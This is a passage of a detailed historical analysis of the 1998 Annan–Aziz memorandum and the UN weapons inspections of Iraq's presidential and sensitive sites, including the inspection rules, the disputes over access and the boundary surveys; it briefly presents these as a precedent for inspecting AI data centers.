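# The 1998 Annan–Aziz memorandum and the inspection of Iraq's presidential sites

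## The dispute over inspecting Iraq's presidential compounds

On 23 February 1998, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan and Iraqi Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz signed a Memorandum of Understanding in Baghdad that opened eight presidential compounds to UN weapons inspectors under special rules. Iraq had kept inspectors out of the compounds for months, and the United States and Britain were preparing to bomb the country in response. Inspectors first used the rules in March and April 1998, and the UN Security Council overrode them in 2002. The dispute goes back to the terms that ended the 1991 Gulf War.

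### What the Security Council demanded

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out early in 1991. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) set the ceasefire terms that April. Iraq had to accept the destruction or removal, under international supervision, of its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and the plants that made them. It also had to renounce nuclear weapons and surrender any material usable in them. It had fifteen days to declare what it held and where.

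The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to international peace. Decisions under Chapter VII bind a state whether or not it agrees to them, and the Council can enforce them with economic sanctions or authorize the use of force. Iraq accepted the terms on 6 April 1991, which brought the formal ceasefire into effect. Although a state can usually withdraw from an arms control treaty, Iraq could not later withdraw from these terms.

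The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the resolution created, inspected Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which already checked civilian nuclear material around the world, inspected the nuclear programme. UNSCOM also supported the IAEA's work and chose the undeclared sites that either body would inspect.

Paragraph 22 of the resolution gave Iraq an incentive to disarm. In August 1990 the Council had forbidden other states to buy Iraqi goods, mainly oil. That ban would end once the Council had approved a compensation scheme for victims of the invasion and agreed that Iraq had completed every disarmament step. A separate paragraph covered sales to Iraq and tied them more loosely to the government's "policies and practices". The Council relied on the inspectors to tell it whether Iraq had disarmed, so billions of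 dollars in oil revenue depended on their reports. But even if they reported that Iraq had disarmed, any of the five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China) could veto the Council's agreement.

In April 1998, UNSCOM reported that it understood the disarmament test to require that Iraq declare everything, that UNSCOM verify the declaration, and that the destruction take place under supervision (United Nations, *Note by the Secretary-General*, 1998). A bare statement that nothing was left could satisfy at most the first requirement.

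Disputes over access began almost at once. In June 1991 Iraqi personnel fired warning shots to keep inspectors away from vehicles carrying nuclear equipment. On 15 August the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 707, which demanded "full, final and complete disclosure" of the weapons programmes and "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to any area, building, record or vehicle that the inspectors wished to see. Taken literally, the resolution did not allow Iraq to negotiate the hour of entry, the makeup of the team or the rooms inspectors could enter.

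In October 1991, UN Security Council resolution 715 approved plans for long-term monitoring. Even after the weapons were destroyed, inspectors would keep watching factories and equipment that could serve either civilian or military purposes, in case Iraq tried to rebuild its arsenal. Iraq's delegate told the Council that the plan amounted to "a new type of occupation", and Iraq did not accept it until November 1993.

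### Why the inspectors looked toward the leadership

Iraq repeatedly changed its account of its weapons. A chronology published by the United Nations records the changes for biological weapons. In April 1991 Iraq declared that it had no programme. That August it admitted to research "for defensive military purposes". In July 1995, after UNSCOM had gathered evidence Iraq could no longer explain away, it conceded that the programme had been offensive but denied having put any agent into a weapon.

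Five weeks later, on 8 August 1995, General Hussein Kamel, who had been in charge of all Iraq's weapons programmes, left for Jordan. Iraq accused him of having hidden information from the inspectors. It withdrew that denial too, admitting that it had made biological weapons, and handed over a large store of documents that he had supposedly concealed on a chicken farm. Iraq also changed its account of the nerve agent VX, as Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who became UNSCOM's Executive Chairman in July 1997, described in the United Nations' *Letter dated 22 January 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998). Until 1995 Iraq denied making any VX. It then declared 260 litres, and by the time Butler wrote, UNSCOM had established a figure of at least 3.9 tonnes.

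Much of the remaining difficulty came from weapons that Iraq had destroyed in 1991 without supervision, in violation of the ceasefire terms. UNSCOM's October 1997 report, the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1997), describes one case, in which Iraq said it had destroyed nine truckloads of missile engine parts and production equipment at a site called Al Alam. When inspectors dug there in September 1997, everything they found fit in one truck and accounted for about 10 to 15 percent of the major engine components. Iraq then said it had secretly dug up most of the parts in 1992 and melted them down, but it produced no documents to support this.

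According to the same report, the inspectors had a good deal of success. UNSCOM could account for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles that Iraq had imported. By 1997 it mainly lacked proof: production records, evidence of destruction, and an explanation of why Iraq had kept some items after the ceasefire. Papers and computer disks could be kept in any office, including one in a palace. According to Diamond and Leklem, in *Iraq Strikes New Deal On Inspections at Special Sites*, UNSCOM hoped to find documents and computer data in the presidential compounds.

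UNSCOM had also begun to investigate who ordered the concealment and which units moved the material. That inquiry led to the people around Saddam Hussein. The Special Republican Guard oversaw the concealment and, as the Washington Institute noted, also protected the regime. When inspectors tried to enter its facilities in March and June 1996, standoffs followed, and in March some teams waited up to 17 hours. Rolf Ekéus, Butler's predecessor, then agreed separate rules for sites that Iraq considered sensitive, but Iraq continued to obstruct inspections. On 17 September 1997, inspectors waiting outside one sensitive site filmed people moving files, burning documents and tipping ash into a river. That September and October, Iraq turned inspectors away from three more places, saying they were "presidential sites".

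### Iraq's case

The Iraqi government disagreed. Aziz argued its case in a letter that Nizar Hamdoon, Iraq's ambassador to the UN, passed to the Council (Hamdoon, 1997, *Letter dated 29 October 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*). Aziz wrote that Iraq had disarmed, put up with thousands of inspections and lost dozens of factories, yet UNSCOM still would not submit the report that would bring paragraph 22 into effect. He blamed the United States, which he said openly wanted to replace Iraq's government and would keep the embargo in place whatever Iraq did. He also said that American inspectors and the American U-2 aircraft that photographed Iraq for UNSCOM were gathering intelligence for a country that had bombed Iraq and might do so again. He offered to admit inspectors from the Council's other permanent members instead.

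In January 1998 Aziz also argued to Butler that no Council document mentioned presidential sites. He said that the resolutions referred to access to sites in general, and that UNSCOM had not tried to enter such places before September 1996. He asked whether UNSCOM really believed that Iraq would keep anthrax in the president's residence, and suggested that if it had, it would have moved the anthrax by then, after so much public argument.

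The point about the Council's wording is weak, because "any and all areas" includes palaces without naming them, and the Council twice rejected Iraq's reading that winter. The remark about moving the anthrax is harder to answer, because it applies to any site where the host can anticipate an inspection.

UNSCOM had good reason not to take Iraq's word on disarmament. Aziz complained to Butler that UNSCOM had been about to close the files in mid-1995, when Kamel, whom he called an "idiot", defected and left the documents behind. Butler concluded that UNSCOM had narrowly avoided endorsing a false account. Yet the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, found no militarily significant stocks of banned weapons. Iraq's 1998 account may well have been close to the truth, but it was in a form that nobody could check.

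Aziz's complaint about sanctions had some basis in the ceasefire terms, because the American veto could block relief even after a favorable report. If he was right about Washington's intentions, opening the compounds would have exposed Iraq's secrets and gained it nothing. His claim about American dominance of UNSCOM is more doubtful. The news agency IPS reported that Aziz put the American share of UNSCOM's personnel at 32 percent, while Butler said Americans made up 14 percent of regular staff. In another report, IPS quoted a UN spokesman who counted six Americans among the roughly 100 inspectors and support staff then in Baghdad.

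### From the expulsions to Annan's journey

The crisis began on 23 October 1997, when the Council threatened Iraq with further sanctions over the blocked inspections, with Russia, China, France, Egypt and Kenya abstaining. Six days later Iraq announced that it would no longer deal with Americans working for UNSCOM and gave them a week to leave. The Council responded with a travel ban on the officials responsible. On 13 November Iraq ordered the Americans out at once, and Butler withdrew most of his other staff with them. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records that this first round ended with an agreement between Russia and Iraq on 20 November, and that the full staff, including the Americans, went back to work two days later.

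Butler travelled to Baghdad in mid-December to ask about access. According to his account, the United Nations' *Letter dated 17 December 1997 from the Executive Chairman* (1997), Aziz said Iraq would not allow inspections of "presidential and sovereign" sites, or flights over them, under any circumstances. When Butler asked whether special arrangements might meet Iraq's concerns about security and dignity, Aziz replied that none could. He also refused Butler's request for a map, which he said would help the United States bomb the sites, but offered to supply one if the Council's president guaranteed in writing that no bombing would ever take place. He confirmed twice that Iraq's position was "absolute". He justified it by citing a Council statement of 3 December, which, according to the British Iraq Inquiry, had acknowledged that UNSCOM should respect Iraq's legitimate concerns. On 22 December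 the Council called the refusal unacceptable.

The next clash was over who carried out the inspections. Scott Ritter, an American whom Iraq had accused of spying, arrived on 11 January 1998 to lead inspection UNSCOM 227. His team visited seven sites the next day, including the headquarters of the General Security directorate and Abu Ghraib prison. That evening Iraq announced that the team could not continue until its membership was "more balanced". Butler counted 44 people from 17 nations on the team in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 12 January 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998), while Iraq counted only the 16 who had been sent for the mission, nine of them American and five British.

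Both counts can be right. Iraq argued in its reply, *Letter dated 13 January 1998 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (UN Security Council, 1998), that UNSCOM's resident staff mostly drove vehicles, ran equipment and watched the perimeter, and that only four of them had joined Ritter's team inside the sensitive sites. Iraq's concern was who entered the sites. It added that the choice of sites had not caused the halt, although it objected at length to Ritter's stated reasons for visiting them, including an allegation that Iraq had tested chemical and biological agents on prisoners in 1995.

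Butler returned to Baghdad on 19 January for talks that went worse than those of December. Aziz now said that there were eight presidential sites, and that each was a whole compound, including every building and all the ground inside the walls. Butler suggested that inspectors follow special procedures in the buildings where the president lived and worked, and the existing rules for sensitive sites everywhere else in the compounds. Aziz proposed instead to postpone both inspection and discussion of the sites until April, and promised only to talk again then. He said that Iraq would stop working with UNSCOM if it saw no prospect of an end to sanctions, and that it was ready to face the consequences, including war.

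By mid-February the United States and its allies had sent more than 30,000 military personnel, 20 warships and 400 combat aircraft to the Gulf area. Diamond and Leklem recount that Washington first said the threatened strikes were meant to force Iraq to admit the inspectors. After criticism in late January, it said the aim was to damage Iraq's ability to make banned weapons and threaten its neighbors. Russia and China opposed any use of force.

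France thought an attack would be out of proportion to a dispute over eight sites. The French government's account, *France and the crisis of the presidential sites in Iraq*, adds that bombing could not destroy weapons whose location nobody knew and would certainly end the monitoring that was continuing everywhere else. French and Russian envoys took proposals for special procedures to Baghdad, and Iraq accepted in principle that inspectors could enter the compounds. France later conceded that diplomacy had worked only when combined with military pressure.

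The practical arrangements were still undecided on 15 February, when Annan sent a technical team to survey the compounds. He arrived in Iraq on the 20th with the Council's unanimous support, met Saddam Hussein, and signed the memorandum with Aziz three days later. The memorandum repeated the demand for immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access and also promised special procedures for the eight compounds.

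In arms control, inspection under agreed limits of this kind is called managed access. The host may protect secrets unrelated to the inspection, provided that the inspectors can still answer the question they came to answer. This is the standard for judging the 1998 rules and their value as a precedent for inspecting AI data centers that hold commercial or military secrets.

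## Which places counted as presidential or sensitive sites

The memorandum's special rules applied only inside eight named compounds. Everywhere else, inspectors followed UNSCOM's existing procedures, which included separate rules for sites that Iraq called sensitive. The type of site determined how many people could enter, how soon, and who had to accompany them.

The presidential sites were the eight compounds listed in the memorandum's annex, including all buildings and land inside their perimeters. Three were in Baghdad (the Republican Palace, Radwaniyah and Sijood) and five elsewhere (Tikrit, Tharthar, Jabal Makhul, Mosul and Basra). A sensitive site was any place that Iraq declared important to its national security. Iraq declared these sites one at a time, when inspectors wanted to enter, so there was no fixed list.

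The two sets of rules also had different origins. Annan negotiated the memorandum with Iraq, and the Security Council endorsed it in Resolution 1154 on 2 March 1998. Ekéus had issued the sensitive-site rules in June 1996 as UNSCOM's chairman. Iraq later described them as an agreement between the two sides, but UNSCOM treated them as its own guidelines and the Council's resolutions as the final authority.

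### The 1996 rules for sensitive sites

Ekéus wrote the rules to end a standoff over inspections in June 1996. An inspection team, UNSCOM 150, tried to enter six sites, most of them connected with the Republican Guard and the Special Republican Guard, and Iraq refused it entry to four. The Security Council demanded access in Resolution 1060 on 12 June, but Iraq turned the team away again the next day. On 14 June an UNSCOM helicopter flew to support the inspection of two blocked sites. The Iraqi pilot on board refused to let it fly over one of them because the site was sensitive, according to the chief inspector's report for UNSCOM (1996). Iraq had been told the flight area a day earlier and had not objected.

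Five days later Ekéus was in Baghdad. Ekéus (1996) reported in *Lettre datée du 24 juin 1996* that Aziz told him Iraq needed assurances about its sovereignty and security before inspectors entered ministries, places linked to state security and certain military installations. Ekéus replied that he could meet this concern with special procedures for a very small number of sites, and Aziz welcomed the idea. On 22 June the two men signed a joint statement in which Iraq again promised immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access, and UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's legitimate security concerns. Ekéus set out the procedures in a separate document of the same date, the "Modalities for inspection of sensitive sites".

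Under these rules, once Iraq declared a site sensitive, no more than four inspectors could go in, and Iraq could delay their entry for a while. During the delay, UNSCOM controlled the entrances and exits and watched the site from a helicopter so that nobody could remove anything unseen.

Scott Ritter, who led several of the inspections to which the rules applied, said in Democracy Now!'s *Scott Ritter on the Untold Story* (2005) that Iraq did everything the inspectors asked in 98 percent of inspections. He said Iraq objected when they came close to the president's security because it believed the CIA was trying to kill him.

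Ekéus had expected the rules to cover few places, but Iraq applied the label to five whole organizations: the Republican Guard, the Special Republican Guard, the General Intelligence Service, the General Security Service and the Special Security Organization. UNSCOM named all five in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1996). These organizations had premises in many places. According to a list that Aziz sent to the Council in June 1997, included in Hamdoon's *Lettre datée du 16 juin 1997* (1997), one UNSCOM team visited at least 17 of their offices and barracks in under two weeks.

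### Whether the 1996 rules worked

Ekéus defended his rules in a statement to the British Iraq Inquiry, which quotes it in *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*. He said the rules guaranteed the inspection of sensitive sites, though with some delay, while UNSCOM kept control of the facility. He added that every Council member except the United States and Britain welcomed them. Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA at the time, recalled in his memoirs that the Americans and some others thought the rules cut back inspection rights the Council had already laid down. Blix believed the Iraqis saw the rules the same way.

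An undated American government paper declassified in 2011, *Why did UNSCOM Executive Director Ekeus agree to the sensitive site modalities?*, is more sympathetic to his position. According to the paper, Ekéus saw no other way to make Iraq comply. He also argued that he had gained something in return, including the right to sample documents unrelated to banned weapons. But the paper also states that Baghdad then used the rules to delay and limit access to security facilities and ministries.

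Iraq's own figures partly support Ekéus, though Iraq had an interest in publishing a high number. Aziz wrote in his June 1997 letter that Ritter's team had entered 40 of the 43 sites it asked for that month, and many of them belonged to the services that had shut inspectors out a year earlier. One of the refusals concerned the political department of the intelligence service, which Aziz said held the service's secrets. Another concerned a presidential security site that inspectors had already visited twice in 1996. Aziz suspected they wanted to return to update their intelligence about it.

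Butler told Aziz in December 1997 that the rules had not worked. The best evidence for his view was that inspectors had filmed documents being burned that September. Ekéus had accepted delay in return for control of the exits. This was reasonable for large objects such as missiles, which could be stopped from leaving a compound. It was much weaker for paper, because somebody inside could still burn files, and by 1997 files were a large part of what UNSCOM was looking for. The four-person limit made matters worse in a big building, where a team that small could see only a few rooms at once.

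### How Iraq put some sites beyond the rules

Less than a month after Ekéus's visit, Iraq began to use a different label. On 16 July 1996 it stopped an inspection team on a road, explaining that the route ran through "presidential areas", and it stopped the team again two days later. The inspectors reached their destination on 21 July, at Aziz's invitation, and found a transport and communications site of the Special Republican Guard rather than a presidential site. In June 1997 the label again kept inspectors from a place that was not itself presidential. Ritter wanted to use a road across presidential land, Iraq offered him another route, and he called off the visit.

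Iraq did not apply the label "presidential site" consistently. Aziz's list of inspections includes a "Presidential site" at Tikrit, which a team visited on 14 March 1997. Ekéus mentioned presidential palaces as an example of the places his rules covered. When Butler came to Baghdad in December 1997, he complained to Aziz that Iraq had put some sites beyond the reach of any rules, which nobody had contemplated in 1996.

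Aziz responded by dividing all of Iraq into five kinds of site and offering different access to each. Butler recorded this in the report that the United Nations circulated on 17 December.

| Kind of site | What Iraq included | Access that Aziz offered |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Factories, sites of the Military Industrialization Corporation, places of past or possible banned activity, military warehouses and camps | Unrestricted |
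| National security | Republican Guard and Special Republican Guard sites, intelligence and security agencies | Under the sensitive-site rules, but never to the most secret rooms |
| Presidential and sovereign | Offices, residences and resorts of the head of state, and the headquarters of ministries | None, and no flights overhead |
| Civilian | Civilian sites and private homes | Only with the owner's permission |
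| Foreign | Foreign companies, diplomatic offices and residences, Arab international organizations | Whatever UNSCOM could arrange with the occupant |

Only the first row met the Council's demand for unrestricted access. The second excluded secret rooms, where a host could hide papers. Aziz said that Iraq would be reluctant even to ask for an owner's permission, because it had no legal authority to do so. Butler told him he had reservations about that claim. The claim mattered because Iraq could have described the chicken farm where Kamel's documents turned up as civilian property.

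Aziz was vaguest about the presidential and sovereign sites. He said only that they were well known and had gates and high walls, and he refused to map them. Iraq was more open with the press. The United Nations' *Press Briefing* (1997) records that on 19 December, three days after Butler's visit ended, reporters at UN headquarters asked Butler about tours of presidential sites that Iraq was giving journalists that day.

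In January 1998 Aziz limited the closed category to the eight presidential compounds and ministry headquarters. A month later, the memorandum's annex left out the ministries, so inspectors could enter them under the rules for sensitive sites. UNSCOM soon tested this change at the Ministry of Defence.

### The changes of December 1997 and their first tests

At the same December meetings Butler asked for better rules at the sensitive sites, and here Aziz gave ground. He accepted three changes:

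- The chief inspector and the senior Iraqi official present would settle the size of the team in each case, in proportion to the size and complexity of the site, and could go above four.
- Iraq would take steps to cut the delays at the gate and at checkpoints on the roads leading to a site.
- As soon as Iraq declared a site sensitive, the chief inspector and an Iraqi minder (an official who accompanied the inspectors) could go in together to make sure that all movement stopped and nobody destroyed documents.

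The last change dealt directly with the burning of papers, because an inspector would be inside the building while the two sides were still discussing how many others could follow. The first change had a weakness, because a team of more than four people needed the agreement of the Iraqi official on the spot, who could delay giving it. Butler had also asked for a guaranteed right to photograph a site from the air or the ground while his team waited, but Aziz did not accept this.

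Iraq broke the new arrangement within a week. On 22 December it failed to give another team, UNSCOM 218, immediate access to a sensitive site, and it let people enter, leave and move around inside. UNSCOM's *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (1998) records the incident.

When Butler returned to Baghdad in January, he reported some improvement. Iraq had let in more than four inspectors on a few occasions, and teams were waiting less. But he had new complaints about what happened after entry, which he thought could defeat an inspection even when Iraq had granted access. Iraqi officials used up time by questioning chief inspectors about their colleagues' nationality and expertise and about what they hoped to find. At some sites, Iraqi personnel hurried ahead of the inspectors, perhaps to clear rooms.

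Aziz played down the minders' questions, saying that the minders had known the inspectors for years and were curious, and that an inspector could decline to answer. But he claimed an official right to ask why a chief inspector wanted more than four people. He had also ordered the head of Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate, the office that dealt with the inspectors, to travel with teams likely to visit sensitive sites. Two people with the authority to demand immediate entry accompanied the Directorate's head. Aziz added that if Iraq wanted to block an inspection, it would do so openly and take the consequences.

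Inspections of sensitive sites went best in March 1998, after the memorandum. UNSCOM 227, the team that Iraq had stopped in January, returned and carried out inspections from 5 to 12 March. Iraq declared several of the sites sensitive, including the Ministry of Defence, and the team entered every site it had chosen. UNSCOM reported that Iraq had fully respected the expanded rules and that the rules had worked satisfactorily, which Butler called a very positive development.

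But this was a single mission, and Iraq had strong reasons to make it succeed. Annan had signed the memorandum less than two weeks earlier, and another refusal could have revived the threat of bombing. The March inspections show that a team could inspect a defence ministry under these rules when the host chose to cooperate, but they are weaker evidence of what the rules could achieve with an uncooperative host.

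On 12 December 1998 Iraq's information minister, Humam Abdel-Khaleq, said in Reuters footage (*UNSCOM Inspectors Resume Full-Scale Operations in Iraq*, 1998) that he foresaw no problems if UNSCOM followed the rules for sensitive sites. The same month Iraqi officials stopped inspectors at the Baghdad headquarters of the ruling Baath Party and, IPS reported, demanded a written list of what they wanted to find. The changes Aziz had accepted a year earlier did not require such a list. The party also did not fit any of his five categories well, although inspectors had visited two of its offices in western Baghdad in June 1997. These events suggest that, because Iraq decided what was sensitive, it could add a new kind of place to the category whenever inspectors took an interest in it.

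### Mapping the eight compounds

UNMOVIC, the UN inspection body that replaced UNSCOM in December 1999, later drew on these disputes in *Observations and Lessons Learned* to advise that future mandates be as specific as possible, since both sides would probably exploit vague language. The original mandate let inspectors go anywhere at any time, but it also mentioned respect for Iraq's sovereignty, which allowed Iraq to contest sensitive and presidential sites.

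In February 1998, Annan also wanted to know where the compounds were and how large they were before he would negotiate over them. He sent a five-member survey team. Staffan de Mistura, a UN official, led two Austrian surveyors, and two UNSCOM staff, one of them a specialist in photo analysis, joined them in Baghdad. De Mistura later said he had three hours' notice of the trip.

The surveyors began with Iraq's maps and asked Iraqi officials to show them each perimeter. They walked, drove and flew around the compounds with two hand-held GPS receivers, recorded the boundary coordinates, and took 523 photographs. They entered as many buildings as time allowed and reported no obstruction. At Mosul and Basra they worked only from the ground. The UN considered helicopter flights in the far north and south unnecessary given the tension at the time, and the team thought photographs from the ground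 could be enough for sites of that size. The team finished on 18 February but went back two days later to see a guard headquarters in the Republican Palace compound.

De Mistura's written report, which the Council received with Annan's *Letter dated 25 February 1998 from the Secretary-General* (1998), put the total area at about 31.5 square kilometres, of which Radwaniyah alone covered about 17.8. Artificial lakes took up roughly 10.2 square kilometres, nearly a third of the total. Most compounds had guesthouses around a lake, with villas and service buildings nearby. The Republican Palace compound also had the offices from which presidential staff ran the daily work of government, which made it the obvious place to look for records.

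In New York on 25 February, de Mistura told reporters that the compounds contained about 1,058 permanent and temporary structures. The United Nations' *Press Briefing by Head of Technical Team's Mission* (1998), which summarises his remarks, gives the area of the smallest site as 0.1 square kilometres, but the written report gives 0.8. The written figure is safer to use because it comes from the surveyors' calculations and the press summary is not an official record.

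Reporters also asked why his measurements were smaller than UNSCOM's earlier estimates. De Mistura replied that his team had reached the actual walls and had not relied on aerial photographs alone. He insisted that his list included every building on UNSCOM's original list. American estimates had been much higher. In a speech at the Pentagon on 17 February, while the survey was under way, President Bill Clinton said that one presidential site covered 40,000 acres (about 160 square kilometres), about the size of Washington, D.C. That is about five times the area the surveyors measured for all eight compounds together.

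The American figure was probably larger because it included land outside the walls that Iraq pointed out to the team. Careless measurement could hardly explain so large a gap. If so, the smaller figure helped the inspectors, because any land outside the perimeter remained open to inspection under the ordinary rules or those for sensitive sites. But the team could not check whether Iraq had pointed out the right walls. It relied on Iraqi officials when recording each perimeter, and it ran out of time to mark the buildings' exact positions on its maps.

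### Warehouses, gun batteries and moving walls

The definition covered every building within the perimeters, whatever its use, including the warehouses and garages that de Mistura's team found there. The Republican Palace compound also contained the headquarters of the Presidential Battalion, which Iraq would probably have declared a sensitive site rather than a presidential one if it had stood anywhere else.

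Butler's January proposal, which sorted buildings by their use, would have protected Iraq's dignity without also protecting storerooms. But inspectors and minders might have argued at every door about what a building was for. A perimeter is easier to apply because anyone with a GPS receiver can tell which side of the line a building is on. However, it also covers anything moved inside it, so Iraq could have changed the rules for an ordinary ministry's documents by carrying them into a compound.

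When inspectors visited Tharthar on 30 March 1998, a question arose over the boundary survey and some air-defence batteries just outside the site. Iraq offered to move the batteries farther away to prevent future confusion, which settled the matter amicably and left the boundary clear. The report on the first visits, which the Council received with Annan's *Letter dated 15 April 1998 from the Secretary-General* (1998), describes the episode. It also showed how easily Iraq could change what stood near a perimeter, and files would be much easier to move than batteries.

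During the March and April visits, questions about boundaries or the accuracy of the February survey arose at five of the eight compounds: Radwaniyah, Tikrit, Tharthar, the Republican Palace and Sijood. At the two smaller Baghdad compounds, the inspectors and their hosts settled the matter with satellite positioning equipment. Inspectors also spent additional days resurveying perimeters, and they revised the boundaries of four compounds. Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy chairman and the leader of the experts, and Lieutenant-General Amer Rashid, Iraq's oil minister, then signed a note recording the new lines.

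The February team had worked fast and relied on Iraq's account of where the walls ran, so its work was likely to need some corrections. Duelfer considered the more exact boundaries one of the main achievements of the visits. Rashid had the authority to settle boundary questions on the spot, which sped up the work.

Duelfer also worried that Iraq might alter part of a compound without telling UNSCOM and cause trouble at the next inspection, so his team proposed that Iraq give 24 hours' notice of any change. Rashid asked him to leave this out of the note because it would imply that inspectors had a continuing right to enter the compounds, which Iraq denied. Duelfer agreed because resolving that dispute was not part of his mission.

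UNSCOM therefore had an agreed record of the eight perimeters as of April 1998, but no promise that it would be told of changes. If Iraq later walled in a neighboring warehouse, inspectors might not learn of it until a minder stopped them outside. They could cite the signed note and insist that the old boundary still applied, but anyone inside would have time to empty the building while they argued.

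## What the memorandum and its procedures required

Two documents governed inspections inside the eight perimeters. The memorandum of 23 February has seven short paragraphs and an annex listing the compounds. The working details are in a second text, the Procedures, which Annan (1998) sent to the Security Council two weeks later in *Letter dated 9 March 1998 from the Secretary-General*. Together, the two texts left nearly every operational decision to the inspectors, but they also added diplomats as observers and included several phrases that Iraq could use to argue for limits.

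### The bargain

In the memorandum, which Annan sent to the Council on 25 February, Iraq reconfirmed that it accepted all relevant Council resolutions and promised UNSCOM and the IAEA "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access". It had made the same promise to Ekéus in June 1996. The memorandum names Resolutions 687 and 715 but not Resolution 707, which demanded access to any area, building or record. A footnote to the Procedures made up for this omission by listing the relevant paragraph of 707 among the inspectors' tasks.

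In return, the UN restated its members' commitment to respect Iraq's sovereignty and territorial integrity, and UNSCOM agreed to respect Iraq's legitimate concerns about "national security, sovereignty and dignity".

Iraq got little on sanctions. The two sides agreed to improve cooperation so that UNSCOM could report "expeditiously" under paragraph 22 of Resolution 687, the clause under which the oil embargo would end. Annan also undertook to bring the lifting of sanctions to the Council's full attention. Neither commitment had a deadline. Annan could hardly promise more, because only the Council could lift sanctions.

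The fourth paragraph created the Special Group, a body of experts and senior diplomats that would supply the teams for the presidential sites. The fifth kept UNSCOM's existing procedures in force everywhere else. Hans Corell, the UN's chief lawyer, said he had tried to preserve UNSCOM's integrity when drafting the text, and that outside the eight sites it was "business as usual". His remarks appear in the United Nations (1998) press summary of Butler's 26 February briefing.

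According to *France and the crisis of the presidential sites in Iraq*, the memorandum adopted French ideas such as the mixed group of experts and diplomats under a new commissioner. French officials had presented their ideas to Butler in Paris in January.

### Who held each decision

Annan wrote the Procedures on his own authority under the memorandum. The Council had asked him to consult Butler and the IAEA's Director General, but neither text required Iraq's consent to the detailed rules.

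| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Whether to enter a presidential site | Butler, the IAEA's Director General, or both |
| The date and hour of entry | Butler, the Director General, or both |
| When to notify Iraq | Butler, the Director General, or both; the Commissioner or a deputy delivered the notice |
| Which experts went, and how many | Butler, the Director General, or both |
| Who led the team | Butler, the Director General, or both |
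| Whether to split the team into smaller groups | The head of the team |
| Which diplomats joined the Special Group | The Secretary-General |
| Which of those diplomats accompanied a team | The Commissioner, who had to send at least two |
| Whether to enter a building after Iraq had commented | The team |
| What went to the Security Council | The Commissioner wrote the report; Butler submitted it through the Secretary-General |

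Iraq made none of these decisions, though it had a right to be notified and could comment on the entry into a particular building. At sensitive sites, such as barracks, the chief inspector had to agree on the size of the team with an Iraqi official, so the rules on team size were better for the inspectors at presidential sites.

The Commissioner was Jayantha Dhanapala, a Sri Lankan diplomat who was also the UN's Under-Secretary-General for Disarmament Affairs. He headed the Special Group, but Butler or the Director General named the head of each team, and the Procedures gave Dhanapala no power to order or stop a search. The diplomatic observers had even less authority. They were to watch whether the memorandum and the Procedures were being implemented "in good faith" and report what they saw.

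Butler told reporters on 26 February that Dhanapala would report to him, and that he would report to the Council through Annan as usual. The Procedures kept that route for the main report but also let the diplomatic observers take any relevant matter directly to Dhanapala. Dhanapala would discuss it with Butler or the Director General and could also raise it with Annan if he thought it necessary. An observer's complaint about an inspector could therefore reach Annan without Butler's approval, although Dhanapala had to keep Butler informed.

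### Notice and team size

It is easy to assume that such special rules guaranteed Iraq a period of warning and limited the number of inspectors. They did neither.

Under paragraph 15, Iraq would receive notice "at a time determined by" Butler or the Director General, which could be a week before the visit or when the team reached the gate. The notice had to give the number of people on the team, including the diplomats, but not the purpose of the visit or the experts' names or nationalities. Iraq therefore had no basis in the Procedures for repeating its January objection to the makeup of Ritter's team. Read literally, paragraph 15 did not require the notice to name the compound either, since it refers only to "a presidential site".

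Diplomats were to accompany the inspectors, and on 26 February a reporter asked Butler how surprise inspections were possible with so many people involved. According to the press summary, he explained the different categories of site but did not address surprise.

The Procedures also set no limit on the number of experts in the Special Group, leaving that to Butler and the Director General. The limit of four inspectors, which may be mistaken for part of the Procedures, originally applied at sensitive sites. The only figure in the Procedures is a minimum of two diplomats for the whole team, so two would be enough even if the head of a large team split it into ten groups.

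### Clauses in tension

The memorandum's third paragraph promises both unrestricted access and respect for Iraq's legitimate concerns. These promises were compatible if "respect" governed only how inspectors behaved, but they conflicted if it limited where inspectors could go. The memorandum does not define a "legitimate" concern or name anyone to decide whether Iraq had one.

The wording favors the narrower meaning. UNSCOM was to respect Iraq's concerns "in the performance of its mandate", which implies that it would still carry out that mandate. But the clause applied to every site in Iraq, because it comes before the paragraph on the eight compounds and is not limited to them. Iraq could cite its dignity at a factory or a party office as readily as at a palace. Only UNSCOM made this commitment, although Iraq owed access to the IAEA as well.

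Paragraph 17 of the Procedures set out specific steps for carrying out the general promise. Inside a compound, the team had to behave in a way that suited the place. It had to take into account any comments from the Iraqi representative about entering a particular building and "then decide upon the appropriate course of action". None of this was to impede the team's ability to do its work. Iraq could therefore explain that a building was the president's bedroom and ask for a smaller party or a short wait, but after considering the request, the team could go in anyway.

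This was a sensible way to handle the conflict, but it left two gaps. Paragraph 17 set no time limit on Iraq's comments, so an official could use them to delay entry while somebody inside moved papers. It also gave the decision to "the team" rather than specifically to its head. The Procedures are unclear about whether the diplomats belonged to the team or only accompanied it, so a diplomat who sympathized with Iraq might have claimed a say in it. That claim would have been weak, because the diplomats' listed functions were to observe and report.

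The phrase "initial and subsequent entries" caused a longer argument. The memorandum applied the special procedures to both and set no final date or maximum number of visits. Iraq later denied that inspectors had a continuing right to return. It could argue that the phrase set the rules for any later visit but did not promise one. That reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the texts. Butler and the Director General were to decide on the need for entry "in each instance", and the Procedures allowed for revision in the light of experience, a provision that would have been pointless if there were to be only one round of visits. The French government also understood that teams could make repeated visits.

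Because the memorandum had no end date, the special procedures also bound the inspectors on every later entry. Even after the first visits, UNSCOM could not go back to its ordinary rules inside the compounds, and it would need at least two diplomats each time.

### The legal standing of the two texts

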